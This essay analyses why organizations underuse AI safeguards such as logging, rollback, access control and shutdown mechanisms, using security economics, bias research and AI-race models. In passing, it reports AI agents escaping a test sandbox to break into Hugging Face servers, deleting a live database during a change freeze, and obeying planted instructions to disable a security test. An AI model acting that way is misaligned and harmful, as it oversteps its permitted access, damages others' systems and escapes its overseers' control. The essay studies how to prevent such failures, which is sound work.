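# Why organizations underadopt cheap general-purpose safeguards for AI systems

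## The four safeguards and how to tell whether they are underused

General-purpose safeguards are measures that limit the harm from a failure, whatever its cause. A fire door, for example, slows smoke whether the fire started in the kitchen or in the wiring. For AI systems, the main ones are logging, rollback, access control and shutdown mechanisms, which engineers used in ordinary computing long before anyone applied them to AI. AI developers, the companies that train models, need them for their own research systems, and the banks, retailers and software firms that use those models need them too.

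The spread of AI agents has made these safeguards more important. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. A chatbot's mistake produces a bad answer that a person may or may not act on, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have paid a bill or deleted a file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. This is expert judgement rather than a count of incidents, but it describes underadoption. Underadoption means leaving out a safeguard whose expected benefit exceeds its full cost, so an incident alone does not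 prove it.

### What each safeguard does

Logging means keeping a record of what an AI system did, complete enough to detect and reconstruct a failure. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that run agents, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that tries to renew a software subscription without being asked. A useful log shows who set the task, which tool the agent used, where the money was to go, which approvals the agent had and what changed as a result. Without that record, the company cannot tell whether the agent misread its instructions, a malicious document hijacked it or an employee told it to pay. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of incidents into faults in how developers built the agent, conditions it met while working and errors in its handling of the task. Investigators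 need activity logs, along with details of the system and its tools, to tell these apart, so a log is useful whatever the cause turns out to be.

Rollback means returning a system or its data to an earlier working state. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a business's live database during a freeze on changes, according to CIO.com's *Your AI agent deletes critical data* (2026). The agent had no built-in way to undo its actions, but a rollback eventually restored the data. The same rollback would have worked after a careless employee's mistake, but it would have done little about a leak, because outsiders would still know what they had read.

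Access control limits which people, programs and AI agents can reach which systems, data and credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open them). Under OpenAI's guide, a coding agent asked to fix a bug may read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but it cannot put the change into the live product. If someone has planted text in the code telling the agent to disable a security test, the agent may well comply, but it can still only propose the change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that such restrictions limit a model's ability to cause harm even if other safeguards fail. By contrast, Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with broad access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable.

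A shutdown mechanism is a tested way to pause or stop an AI system, with someone authorized to use it. If a shop's customer-service agent starts emailing the wrong refund amount to every customer, an employee has to be able to stop it in minutes, before anyone knows why it happened. OpenAI explains that this takes two actions, because ending the task may leave a credential valid in another service, and revoking the credential does not halt work already under way. Casper and colleagues also want the mechanism placed where the agent cannot tamper with it, with milder steps such as slowing or pausing available before full termination. The mechanism is less useful if it cannot stop one agent without stopping the rest. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that some business platforms only let a customer stop all of its agents at once, and a manager may hesitate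 to do that over one faulty refund.

Because each safeguard covers many causes of harm, it serves people with different worries. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* lists logging under accountability, safety and security, and kill switches under safety and human control. This generality has limits. An attacker who alters the log, or an agent capable enough to work around its restrictions, can remove the protection against every other hazard too. Casper and colleagues say their guidance covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It does not address agents that pursue the wrong goals while functioning as engineered.

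### Absent, partly applied or ignored

An adoption figure alone may not show whether a safeguard is missing, covers only some of the systems that need it, or works as designed but raises alarms that nobody acts on. Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing companies' internal controls, separates a control that is missing or badly designed from a well-designed one that does not operate as designed, or whose operator lacks the authority or competence to use it.

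An incident at OpenAI shows both partial coverage and inaction. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning. (A monitor is software or a person that checks an AI system's activity and raises an alert.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but did not run on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the investigation.

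Another monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious network scanning on June 27, about two weeks before the break-in, and responders traced the activity to one of the tests. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Stopping it might not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI took the affected service offline on July 5, restarted the tests on July 7 and suffered the larger failure anyway. Still, a rule about who stops a test, and on what evidence, might have fixed what went wrong on June 27, whereas buying another monitor would not have. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

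The outright absence of a safeguard is the hardest of these to establish from outside. Staufer and colleagues' index covers 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that act autonomously have no documented stop option. The index marks a field "none found" where its researchers saw no public information and "none" where they confirmed absence, so adding the two together would count some undocumented safeguards as missing. Scores that outsiders give AI companies have the same problem.

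The opposite mistake is to treat a year without incidents as proof that the safeguards work. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors must test a control directly and cannot infer from finding no errors that it is effective. Similarly, a stop button that nobody has pressed does not yet meet the definition of a shutdown mechanism given above.

### What a safeguard costs in full

The visible costs of these safeguards are storage, tools and salaries. A monitor built on a language model also uses computing power for every action it checks, and it slows the system down. Smaller monitoring models are cheaper, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they may be less accurate.

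Delay can far outweigh both. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it raised its security standards. Part of the reason was concern about an upcoming model's hacking ability, so not all of the delay can be attributed to missing safeguards. Adding them from the start would presumably have taken some time, but less than the delay did.

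Safeguards also slow people down, because they have to wait for permissions and click through confirmations. OpenAI warns companies that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push employees toward tools with less oversight. Too many confirmation requests also wear users out, and they begin approving without reading, a problem that Casper and colleagues call approval fatigue. The requests then still take up users' time but no longer work as a check.

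Thorough logging of an agent's work creates a privacy risk, often for people outside the organization. The logs may contain customers' messages or medical details, all of which would be exposed if someone stole them.

The word "cheap" needs care because software is only part of the expense of a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum describes keeping logs for later analysis as cost-effective, which is easy to believe for storage, but someone must also decide what to record, redact the sensitive parts and deal with the alerts. Changing a permission setting takes a minute. Working out what each of several hundred agents needs is slow, and the company has to look again whenever a connected tool gains a new function. Restoring a database from a backup is routine, whereas reversing an agent's actions across three suppliers' systems requires agreeing beforehand who will do it. *The Law of Stop*, a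 2026 article, argues that the metaphor of a kill switch obscures how hard it is to design an effective stop for an agent. The switch itself may cost almost nothing, but the company must also pay for on-call staff and drills, and it loses business each time someone uses the switch. A critic who counts only the software will therefore find underadoption nearly everywhere, even though a manager who counts every hour of staff time may find very little.

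### The expected-loss benchmark

Economists of computer security have a standard way to settle such arguments. Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, and a safeguard is worth having if it cuts expected loss by more than it costs. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb set this out formally in 2002. In their model, which *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates, an attack comes with probability *p*, succeeds with probability *v* and costs *L*. Spending *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*. The net benefit is then

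(*v* − *S*) × *p* × *L* − *z*

and the best level of spending is the point where one more dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Suppose a company faces a 1-in-100 chance each year of an AI failure that would cost $50 million, an expected loss of $500,000 a year. Logging would halve that chance by helping staff catch some failures early, saving an expected $250,000 a year. If the full cost of logging is $200,000 a year, the company would gain an expected $50,000 a year by adopting it, so failing to do so is underadoption.

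The margin is thin, however. If the $200,000 covers only software and salaries, and friction and delay add another $60,000, logging costs more than it saves. The same is true if the yearly chance of failure is 1 in 200, since logging then saves only $125,000. In either case the company is right to go without logging, though it will look careless if a failure happens. Nobody knows the probability of rare failures in new systems well enough to be sure whether a company should adopt a safeguard, so it is safest to conclude that a safeguard is underused when its benefit is several times its cost.

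Gordon and Loeb showed that, for the two families of curves they used to link spending to risk, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of expected loss. Here that is roughly $184,000, so a company would do better with a slightly smaller logging system if it could buy one. Buying the $200,000 system is still better than buying none, which is enough for a finding of underadoption. The benchmark also assumes a risk-neutral organization, as *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) states for the same model. Such an organization considers a 1-in-100 chance of losing $50 million no worse than a certain bill for $500,000. A risk-averse company would pay more for protection.

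### Five hazards and one budget

Organizations can easily undervalue general-purpose protection because they tend to justify spending one hazard at a time. Suppose logging still costs $200,000 a year and saves $60,000 on each of five hazards: hijacked agents, software bugs, misread instructions, stolen credentials and misuse by employees. The security team compares the $60,000 it would save on hijacking with the $200,000 cost and declines. The teams responsible for the other four hazards do the same, and each team's calculation is correct. But the savings total $300,000, so the company has turned down a net gain of $100,000 a year. If each team had paid $40,000 toward a shared system, each would have been $20,000 better off.

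The shared total also omits hazards that nobody has thought to list. Logs help with those too, and the Frontier Model Forum regards logs as particularly important as developers face unfamiliar risks from autonomous systems.

The five savings can be added together only if nothing else has already prevented the same losses. If strict access control has halved the expected loss from every hazard, logging might save $30,000 on each, or $150,000 in all, which would no longer cover its cost. An organization with three of the four safeguards may therefore be sensible to go without the fourth, but this reasoning is a much weaker justification for having none.

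### Whose losses count

Suppose instead that the company bears only $30 million of the $50 million loss, and customers and other firms bear the remaining $20 million. Logging then saves the company $150,000 a year, less than the $200,000 it costs, so the company is right to refuse it if only its own losses count. But logging also saves everyone else $100,000 a year, which brings the total benefit to $250,000 and makes the refusal a mistake if all losses count. Private underadoption is judged by the organization's own losses and social underadoption by everyone's, so this refusal is only social underadoption.

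In 2015, Gordon and colleagues extended the original model to include losses to others. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), they found that the socially best level of spending rises by at most 37% of the expected loss to others.

The Hugging Face incident shows how losses can be split between an AI developer and others. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products, but its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident also delayed OpenAI's research and took up engineering time, so its own loss was far from zero. But counting only the harm to OpenAI's products would have left out most of the damage.

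Private underadoption means that an organization uses a safeguard less than its own interests warrant, because of bias, poor information or split budgets. Better advice or a better default setting may be enough to correct this. When the shortfall is only social, more adoption would be worthwhile for society but not for the organization. Accurate advice will then support its refusal, and someone has to change what it pays or what the law requires. Counting the effects on outsiders does not always favour more protection. Customers lose privacy when their messages are logged, so a company that counts only its own expenses can record too much as easily as too little.

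## Economic and psychological explanations of missing protection

Economists and psychologists have proposed at least seven explanations for missing safeguards, and the right remedy depends on which is true. Most of their work concerns floods, earthquakes and airline bombs. Only the models of racing deal directly with AI developers, so applying the other explanations to AI takes some inference.

### The cost of finding out

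People often fail to insure against rare, large losses even at a favourable price. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that this can be reasonable, because finding out how likely a rare event is takes effort. *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001), an early draft of that paper, gives the buyer three options: ignore the insurance, research it before deciding, or buy it without research. Ignoring it is best when the expected benefit of research does not justify the effort.

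The company in the earlier logging example would gain $50,000 a year from logging if its yearly chance of a serious AI failure is 1 in 100, but nobody there knows the chance. To estimate it, staff would have to review what each agent can do, look for past near misses and get quotes from suppliers, at a cost of $60,000. If the company replaces its agents every year, the estimate is out of date within a year. The review then costs $10,000 more than the most the company could gain from it, so the company never examines the safeguard.

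The case for ordering a review is even weaker if the review might not support logging. Suppose the manager thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. At 1 in 200 logging is not worth its cost, so the review would lead to adoption only half the time, and its value falls to $25,000 a year. Adopting without a review would lose an expected $12,500 a year, so doing nothing is the best of the three options. But if one review stayed valid for three years, it would be worth $75,000, and the manager should order it.

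On this theory, adoption should rise when assessment becomes cheaper, even if the risk and the price of the safeguard stay the same. Large companies should also adopt more than small ones, because they can spread one review over many systems. The obvious remedy is for an outside party, such as an industry body, to assess the safeguard once and publish the results. Kunreuther and Pauly also recommend covering several risks in one policy. Similarly, one review of logging could cover every hazard that logging guards against. They also recommend stating the odds over a longer period. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 becomes about 22% over 25 years, which is harder to dismiss.

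However, the theory makes the awkward assumption that a company that has never looked at a risk knows roughly what looking would be worth. Kunreuther and Pauly's draft itself cites evidence that many people never ask about probabilities at all, which suggests that some of the neglect does not come from calculation.

### Six biases

In *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*, Kunreuther and Meyer (2020) summarize six biases from their 2017 book, *The Ostrich Paradox*. In their account, people misjudge safeguards that are worth examining and worth having.

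**Myopia** is weighing present costs against future benefits over too short a period. Kunreuther and Heal (2012), in *Managing Catastrophic Risk*, describe elected officials who oppose protective spending because it will not pay off before the next election, an attitude they call "Not in My Term of Office". Similarly, a shutdown mechanism might cost a company $600,000 to build and save it an expected $250,000 a year for five years. Discounted at 10% a year, those savings are worth about $950,000, but a manager who looks only two years ahead counts at most $500,000 and rejects the mechanism.

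**Amnesia** means forgetting the lessons of past disasters too quickly. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of the 1918 influenza epidemic, whose lessons had faded long before SARS appeared. Companies could forget much faster, for example when the engineers who restored a deleted database move to other jobs and their successors stop testing the backups.

**Optimism** means underestimating the chance of a loss. Kunreuther and Heal recount that after the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, American insurers kept covering terrorism in most commercial policies without charging for it. The September 2001 attacks then cost insurers and their reinsurers more than $35 billion.

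**Inertia** is a preference for the current arrangement or the default when the benefits of changing it are uncertain. Before Hurricane Katrina, emergency planners in New Orleans knew the city needed to prepare, but they put off the decision because they were unsure which investments to make. Similarly, an administrator who cannot tell which permissions an AI agent needs may leave the supplier's broad defaults in place.

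**Simplification** means attending to only some of the relevant facts. In Napa, California, the US Army Corps of Engineers proposed conventional flood defences and overlooked restoring wetlands to absorb the water until a local coalition suggested it. A security team that thinks only about keeping attackers out might similarly overlook rollback.

**Herding** means basing a choice on what others do. A bank might give AI agents access to its customer records without adequate logs because three competitors have already done so.

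Myopia, optimism and inertia have the best support. Experimenters have repeatedly found that people discount the near future too steeply, treat small chances as zero and stay with the status quo. The support for amnesia is less direct. People judge a risk by how easily they can recall examples, but this finding concerns individual memory, and an organization also has records, procedures and staff turnover. Simplification is so broad that almost any oversight fits it, although people do ignore the odds in experiments. Herding explains little until someone rules out good reasons for copying, such as a belief that competitors have already studied the problem.

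Research on large firms points to the same three biases. *Mastering Catastrophic Risk* (Kunreuther and Useem, 2023) drew on interviews with directors, executives and managers at more than a hundred S&P 500 companies. Kunreuther and Useem told The Pennsylvania Gazette that myopia, excessive optimism and inertia had led many of these firms to underestimate possible disasters. But Kunreuther had helped write the list of biases, and it is hard to tell from interviews whether a judgement was biased or was reasonable but turned out badly.

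If biases are the cause, presenting a choice differently should change adoption even when its costs and benefits stay the same. Kunreuther and Meyer match a remedy to each bias. For homeowners at risk of flooding, they suggest a loan that spreads the upfront cost, vivid reminders of past floods, the odds of a flood over 25 years, default insurance that people can opt out of, a worst-case scenario and a seal of approval for protected houses. For an AI agent, the equivalent of opt-out insurance would be logging that is on by default.

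A burst of adoption after an accident is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Kunreuther told an interviewer in Treasury & Risk's *A Risk by Any Other Name* (2013) that corporations behave very differently after a disaster, and that it is hard to get them to act beforehand. Forgetfulness and optimism would produce this pattern, but so would the cost of investigating the risk, since an accident gives the company information that it had not thought worth paying for. Adoption that faded again while the risk stayed the same would be stronger evidence of bias.

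### Unprotected neighbours

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models situations in which one party's protection is worth less when others stay unprotected. It uses the example of Pan Am flight 103, which was destroyed by a bomb in 1988. The bomb was in a bag that terrorists had checked in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London. However carefully Pan Am screened its own passengers' luggage, it was still exposed to bags from other airlines.

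Their simplest version has two identical firms, each of which either invests in protection or does not. It needs four quantities, given here for one year:

- *c* is the cost of the protection.
- *p* is the chance that an unprotected firm's own systems cause it a loss.
- *L* is the size of the loss.
- *q* is the chance that an unprotected neighbour causes the firm a loss.

The model assumes that protection removes all of the firm's own risk and none of the neighbour's. It also assumes that a firm can suffer the loss only once, so a second failure adds no damage. The theft of a secret AI model is a reasonable example, because another theft makes little difference once thieves have published it.

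If the neighbour invests, the firm can pay *c* or accept an expected loss of *pL*. It invests if

*c* < *pL*

If the neighbour does not invest, a protected firm pays *c* and still expects to lose *qL*. An unprotected firm expects to lose *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*. The factor (1 − *p*) is there because the neighbour's failure does fresh damage only if the firm has not already caused its own loss. Protection is therefore worthwhile only if *c* + *qL* is less than *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, which simplifies to

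*c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

Suppose *p* = 0.02, *L* = $100 million, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = $1.5 million. Each firm's expected cost, including the protection, is then as follows:

| | Neighbour invests | Neighbour does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | $1.5 million | $51.5 million |
| Firm does not invest | $2 million | $51 million |

It is stable for both firms to invest in protection, and also for neither to invest (economists call these outcomes Nash equilibria). If both invest, a firm that drops its protection raises its cost from $1.5 million to $2 million. If neither invests, a firm that buys protection alone raises its cost from $51 million to $51.5 million. Each firm is $49.5 million better off when both invest than when neither does. The cost of protection lies between the two limits, *p*(1 − *q*)*L* = $1 million and *pL* = $2 million.

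These numbers exaggerate the problem for two firms. A single neighbour whose systems fail in 2% of years is unlikely to damage the firm in 50% of years. With a more plausible *q* of 0.01, the lower limit rises to $1.98 million, and protection costing $1.5 million is worthwhile whatever the neighbour does. But Kunreuther and Heal show that the risk builds up in a computer network, where one unprotected machine can infect all the others. With 69 unprotected neighbours, each with an independent 1% chance of infecting the firm, the combined chance is about 50% and the lower limit returns to $1 million. The incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows. The example therefore fits a firm that shares suppliers and credentials with dozens of others better than it fits a pair of firms.

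The assumption that the loss happens only once matters just as much. If losses added up, the neighbour would cost the firm *qL* whether or not the firm protected itself, so the firm's decision would depend only on how *c* compares with *pL*. A company that can restore a deleted database, and then have it deleted again, is closer to the case where losses add up.

Where the model does apply, linked firms should mostly adopt or abstain together, and a firm should become more willing to invest once its neighbours have. A credible promise that they will invest may be enough. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could have required its members to screen bags and refuse transfers from airlines that did not. In the numerical example, a fine of slightly more than $500,000 a year for unprotected firms would also work, because investing would then be cheaper whatever the neighbour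 did, so neither firm would end up paying the fine. When firms differ in size or exposure, investment by a few of them may lead the rest to invest, and *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives the conditions for this.

Promises to invest stop working if protection costs more than *pL*. At $3 million a year, each firm would rather go unprotected even if its neighbour invested, yet both would be far better off paying $3 million than facing an expected loss of $51 million. Getting them to invest would take a subsidy, a larger fine or a mandate.

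### Losses to outsiders and limited liability

Berger and colleagues call disregard for harm to outsiders "external risk neglect" and point out that it is rational for the person deciding. In their example, towns around St. Louis build levees to keep floodwater out. The levees push the water onto neighbouring towns, which build their own.

Limited liability widens the gap between private and social losses. Shareholders can normally lose only what they invested, so damage beyond the company's assets and insurance falls on others. Suppose an uninsured start-up worth $100 million runs an agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage. Tighter access control would halve that chance and cost $200,000 a year. It would reduce society's expected losses by $1 million a year, but the owners' by only $50,000. The owners would refuse even if a court would hold the start-up liable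 for all the damage, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth.

Protection is therefore likely to be weakest where outsiders bear most of the harm, and where a company is small compared with the damage it could do. A large developer with valuable assets has more reason to be careful than a start-up running the same agent. Liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company is worth. For larger harms, the law would have to require insurance or the safeguard itself.

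Berger and colleagues explain why bargaining, lawsuits and regulation work poorly against this kind of harm. Nobody can see a rise in risk directly, its source may be hard to trace, and the people exposed may live under another government or not have been born yet. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep poor logs, so stricter liability could make logging worse unless the law also requires the records. That requirement would also need enforcement. According to Kunreuther and Heal, small chemical firms have little financial reason to follow safety rules when inspections are unlikely and fines are low.

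### Conflict inside the firm

A safeguard can benefit a company even if nobody with the power to adopt it wants it. Suppose the head of product gets a bonus for launching an AI agent in March. Making the agent ask for approval before each payment would delay the launch to April and cost the product team $80,000, but save the legal and security departments an expected $300,000. The company would gain an expected $220,000, but if the head of product decides, the agent will launch without the approval step.

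Economists call it an agency problem when someone who decides on another's behalf has different interests. Berger and colleagues say that efforts to claim credit or avoid blame also distort organizations' decisions about risk, and that people hide information to serve their own ends. These problems affect spending on protection more than most other spending, because everyone notices a late launch but a manager can hardly take credit for preventing a failure. An engineer who shuts down a healthy system may take all the blame for the lost business, but would share the blame with the whole team for failing to stop a faulty one.

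AI developers show signs of such conflict. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that several prominent safety researchers at leading laboratories resigned in 2024, concerned that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. They included members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI. The resignations are good evidence of a disagreement, but they do not show that the disputed precautions were worth taking.

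If internal conflict is the cause, a company should readily adopt safeguards that don't slow anyone down, such as storing more logs, and resist those that delay a powerful team. Moving the decision to another executive should change the outcome even if the expense and delay stay the same. Giving senior managers more information may achieve little, because those who would lose from the safeguard often control what senior managers are told. The company could instead charge the product team for the expected losses it creates, or let someone with no stake in the launch date stop the launch. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest tying bonuses to results over several years, which would help with myopia too.

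### Competition for speed

A company whose managers all agree about a risk may still cut precautions to keep up with a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

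Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. Per unit of safety cut, the team gains *se*/μ. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it wins, which costs 1/*n* per unit. The team stops cutting when the two are equal:

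*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

Where the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five teams. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. The model predicts weaker precautions when there are more rivals, when losing is worse and when skipping precautions can offset a larger gap in capability.

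Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. In their two-team example with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also knows its rival's. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Their two firms can speed up or pause at any time and respond to each other, but a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they cannot respond. AI developers watch one another for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can respond seems more realistic.

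Their model also suggests that racing is not inevitable. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and mutual restraint are stable at intermediate levels, and only restraint is stable when the danger is high. *Strategic Preemption* is more pessimistic because it assumes that the winner takes everything. Investors facing a large and uncertain loss would normally wait, but in such a race waiting does not protect the slower party from the leader's mistakes.

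*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for a race between three AI developers. It models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. When the developers race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on the share of computing power used for research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, so the comparison is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

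In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all developers. Gan is therefore doubtful about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each developer still gains as much from going faster as it did before. The audits could reduce risk in other ways.

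These models explain a failure to delay a release or pause a training run better than they explain a missing log or an untested stop button. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, but most logging slows a developer very little. A race is therefore a poor explanation for leaving logging out, unless the engineers who would set it up are busy with something more urgent. Nor does a race explain missing safeguards at a bank that uses AI to process invoices, since the bank is not trying to build the first powerful AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) does provide some behavioural support for the basic idea. The study's planned hypotheses failed, but in later exploratory analyses, participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so.

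A remedy has to change the race for every developer. Developers could accept a common rule with penalties, or reduce how much the loser would lose. Armstrong and colleagues mention joint projects and mergers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from their model and proposes that firms promise in advance to share extraordinary profits, which would make finishing second less costly.

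### Hidden costs and sensible refusals

Underadoption may be less common than the other theories imply. Managers who turn down a safeguard may know of costs or overlapping controls that an outside critic misses. For example, a shop that removes an approval step because customers abandon their orders while waiting may be making a good decision, even if it later issues a few mistaken refunds.

Organizations can spend too much on protection. After toxic waste seeped into homes at Love Canal in New York State in the 1970s, the US government spent heavily on cleaning up such sites. Berger and colleagues argue that the money would have reduced risk far more elsewhere. People can also be careful about rare losses. In Kunreuther and Pauly's online experiment on hurricane insurance, described in *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, 63% of participants behaved consistently with the standard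 theory of rational choice.

If this view is right, companies will adopt a safeguard without persuasion once it becomes cheaper to use, and companies forced to adopt it will lose money. On this view, the right response is to build better tools or do nothing. A mandate would do harm unless outsiders gained more than the companies lost.

A trial could test whether hidden costs explain why companies refuse logging. Researchers could give randomly chosen companies a year of free logging, including the staff time, and then require each company to actively choose whether to pay for it, because inertia could otherwise keep even a bad system running. Most companies would drop logging if hidden costs were their reason for refusing it, but many would keep it if they had simply never examined it. A low renewal rate would not prove that society is better off without logging, however, because companies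 whose failures mainly hurt outsiders might also drop it. Without some test of this kind, defenders of the hidden-cost explanation can treat every refusal as proof of a cost that nobody has measured.

Several explanations can apply to one company at once, and they may differ between safeguards. For example, a developer might leave logging off out of inertia but refuse to pause a training run for fear of falling behind a rival. Changing the default settings would then fix only the logging.

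| Explanation | Prediction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding out | Cheaper assessment raises adoption, even at the same risk and price | Published assessments; one review covering many hazards |
| Six biases | Defaults, wording and reminders change adoption, even at the same costs and benefits | Safeguards on by default; longer time frames; spread-out costs |
| Interdependent security | Linked firms adopt together or abstain together | Joint commitments, fines or a rule for the whole group |
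| Losses to outsiders and limited liability | Protection is weakest where others bear the harm or it exceeds the firm's assets | Liability, compulsory insurance or a mandate |
| Conflict inside the firm | Safeguards that delay a powerful team go missing | Charge teams for expected losses; independent authority to stop |
| Competition for speed | Precautions that cost time weaken as rivals multiply | Binding common rule; shared gains |
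| Hidden costs | Firms that try the safeguard drop it; cheaper tools spread unaided | Lower the cost, or accept the refusal |

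## Experiments and insurance records on rare losses

Insurance is a good test of these explanations because its price and expected payout are both sums of money, so a researcher can work out whether turning it down was a mistake. Experimenters set both figures, while economists who study real households estimate them from the records of the US government's flood-insurance programme. The results conflict. Homeowners often leave rare disasters uninsured even at a bargain price, but in several experiments people were more willing to insure against rare losses than common ones.

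### Rare losses in the laboratory

Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, asked people to imagine drawing one ball from an urn of 1,000, where a blue ball meant losing points and a red ball meant no loss. One urn had a single blue ball with a penalty of 1,000 points, and another had 250 blue balls with a penalty of 4 points each. Every urn had the same expected loss of 1 point, and insurance always cost 1 point. Participants bought more insurance against the frequent small losses than against the rare large one. Economists usually assume that people are risk-averse and will pay extra for certainty, which should make them most eager to insure against the 1,000-point loss.

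Slovic and colleagues discussed two explanations. People may feel each additional point of loss less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points seems much less than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. Or they may refuse to protect themselves against a loss, however large, if its probability is below some threshold.

The participants had no money at stake, and the instruction to finish with as few negative points as possible may have steered their choices. Someone who skips insurance on the rarest urn has a 99.9% chance of losing nothing, while buying it means losing a point for certain, so skipping it is the most likely way to do well. However, *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) describes a version played as a five-hour computer farming game, in which players' earnings set their wages. Players chose crops and fertilizers and decided each year which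 natural hazards to insure against. They too preferred to cover the more likely, smaller losses.

*To Insure or not to Insure?* (Theil, 2000) found the reverse pattern among 118 students in Vienna. It gave them a similar set of choices, but stated the losses in money and the odds as the number of losses per thousand cases. Insurance again cost exactly the expected loss.

| Losses per thousand | Size of loss | Students choosing insurance |
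|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 250 | 400 | 28.2% |

Theil concluded that the 1977 result was an artefact of using points and urns. Theil pooled the answers of 491 people from four groups and found that choices varied with how the experimenters expressed the losses and odds, but hardly at all with whether they asked the questions together or one at a time. This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because only the 1977 group played for points and only the Vienna group saw odds per thousand. Anything else unusual about those two groups could have caused the difference.

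Three economists tested the comparison with real money in 2009. Their participants took a general-knowledge quiz, for which all but one earned $60. They then faced 18 gambles, each with a stated chance of losing some or all of that money, and decided each time whether to insure. The experimenters drew one of the 18 at random and settled it in cash, so any choice could affect how much a participant kept. When the expected loss and the insurer's markup stayed the same, participants bought more insurance against the rarer losses. The economists concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes, something besides the low probability must be responsible. Losing $60 earned in a quiz is much less serious than losing a house, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to ignore small chances.

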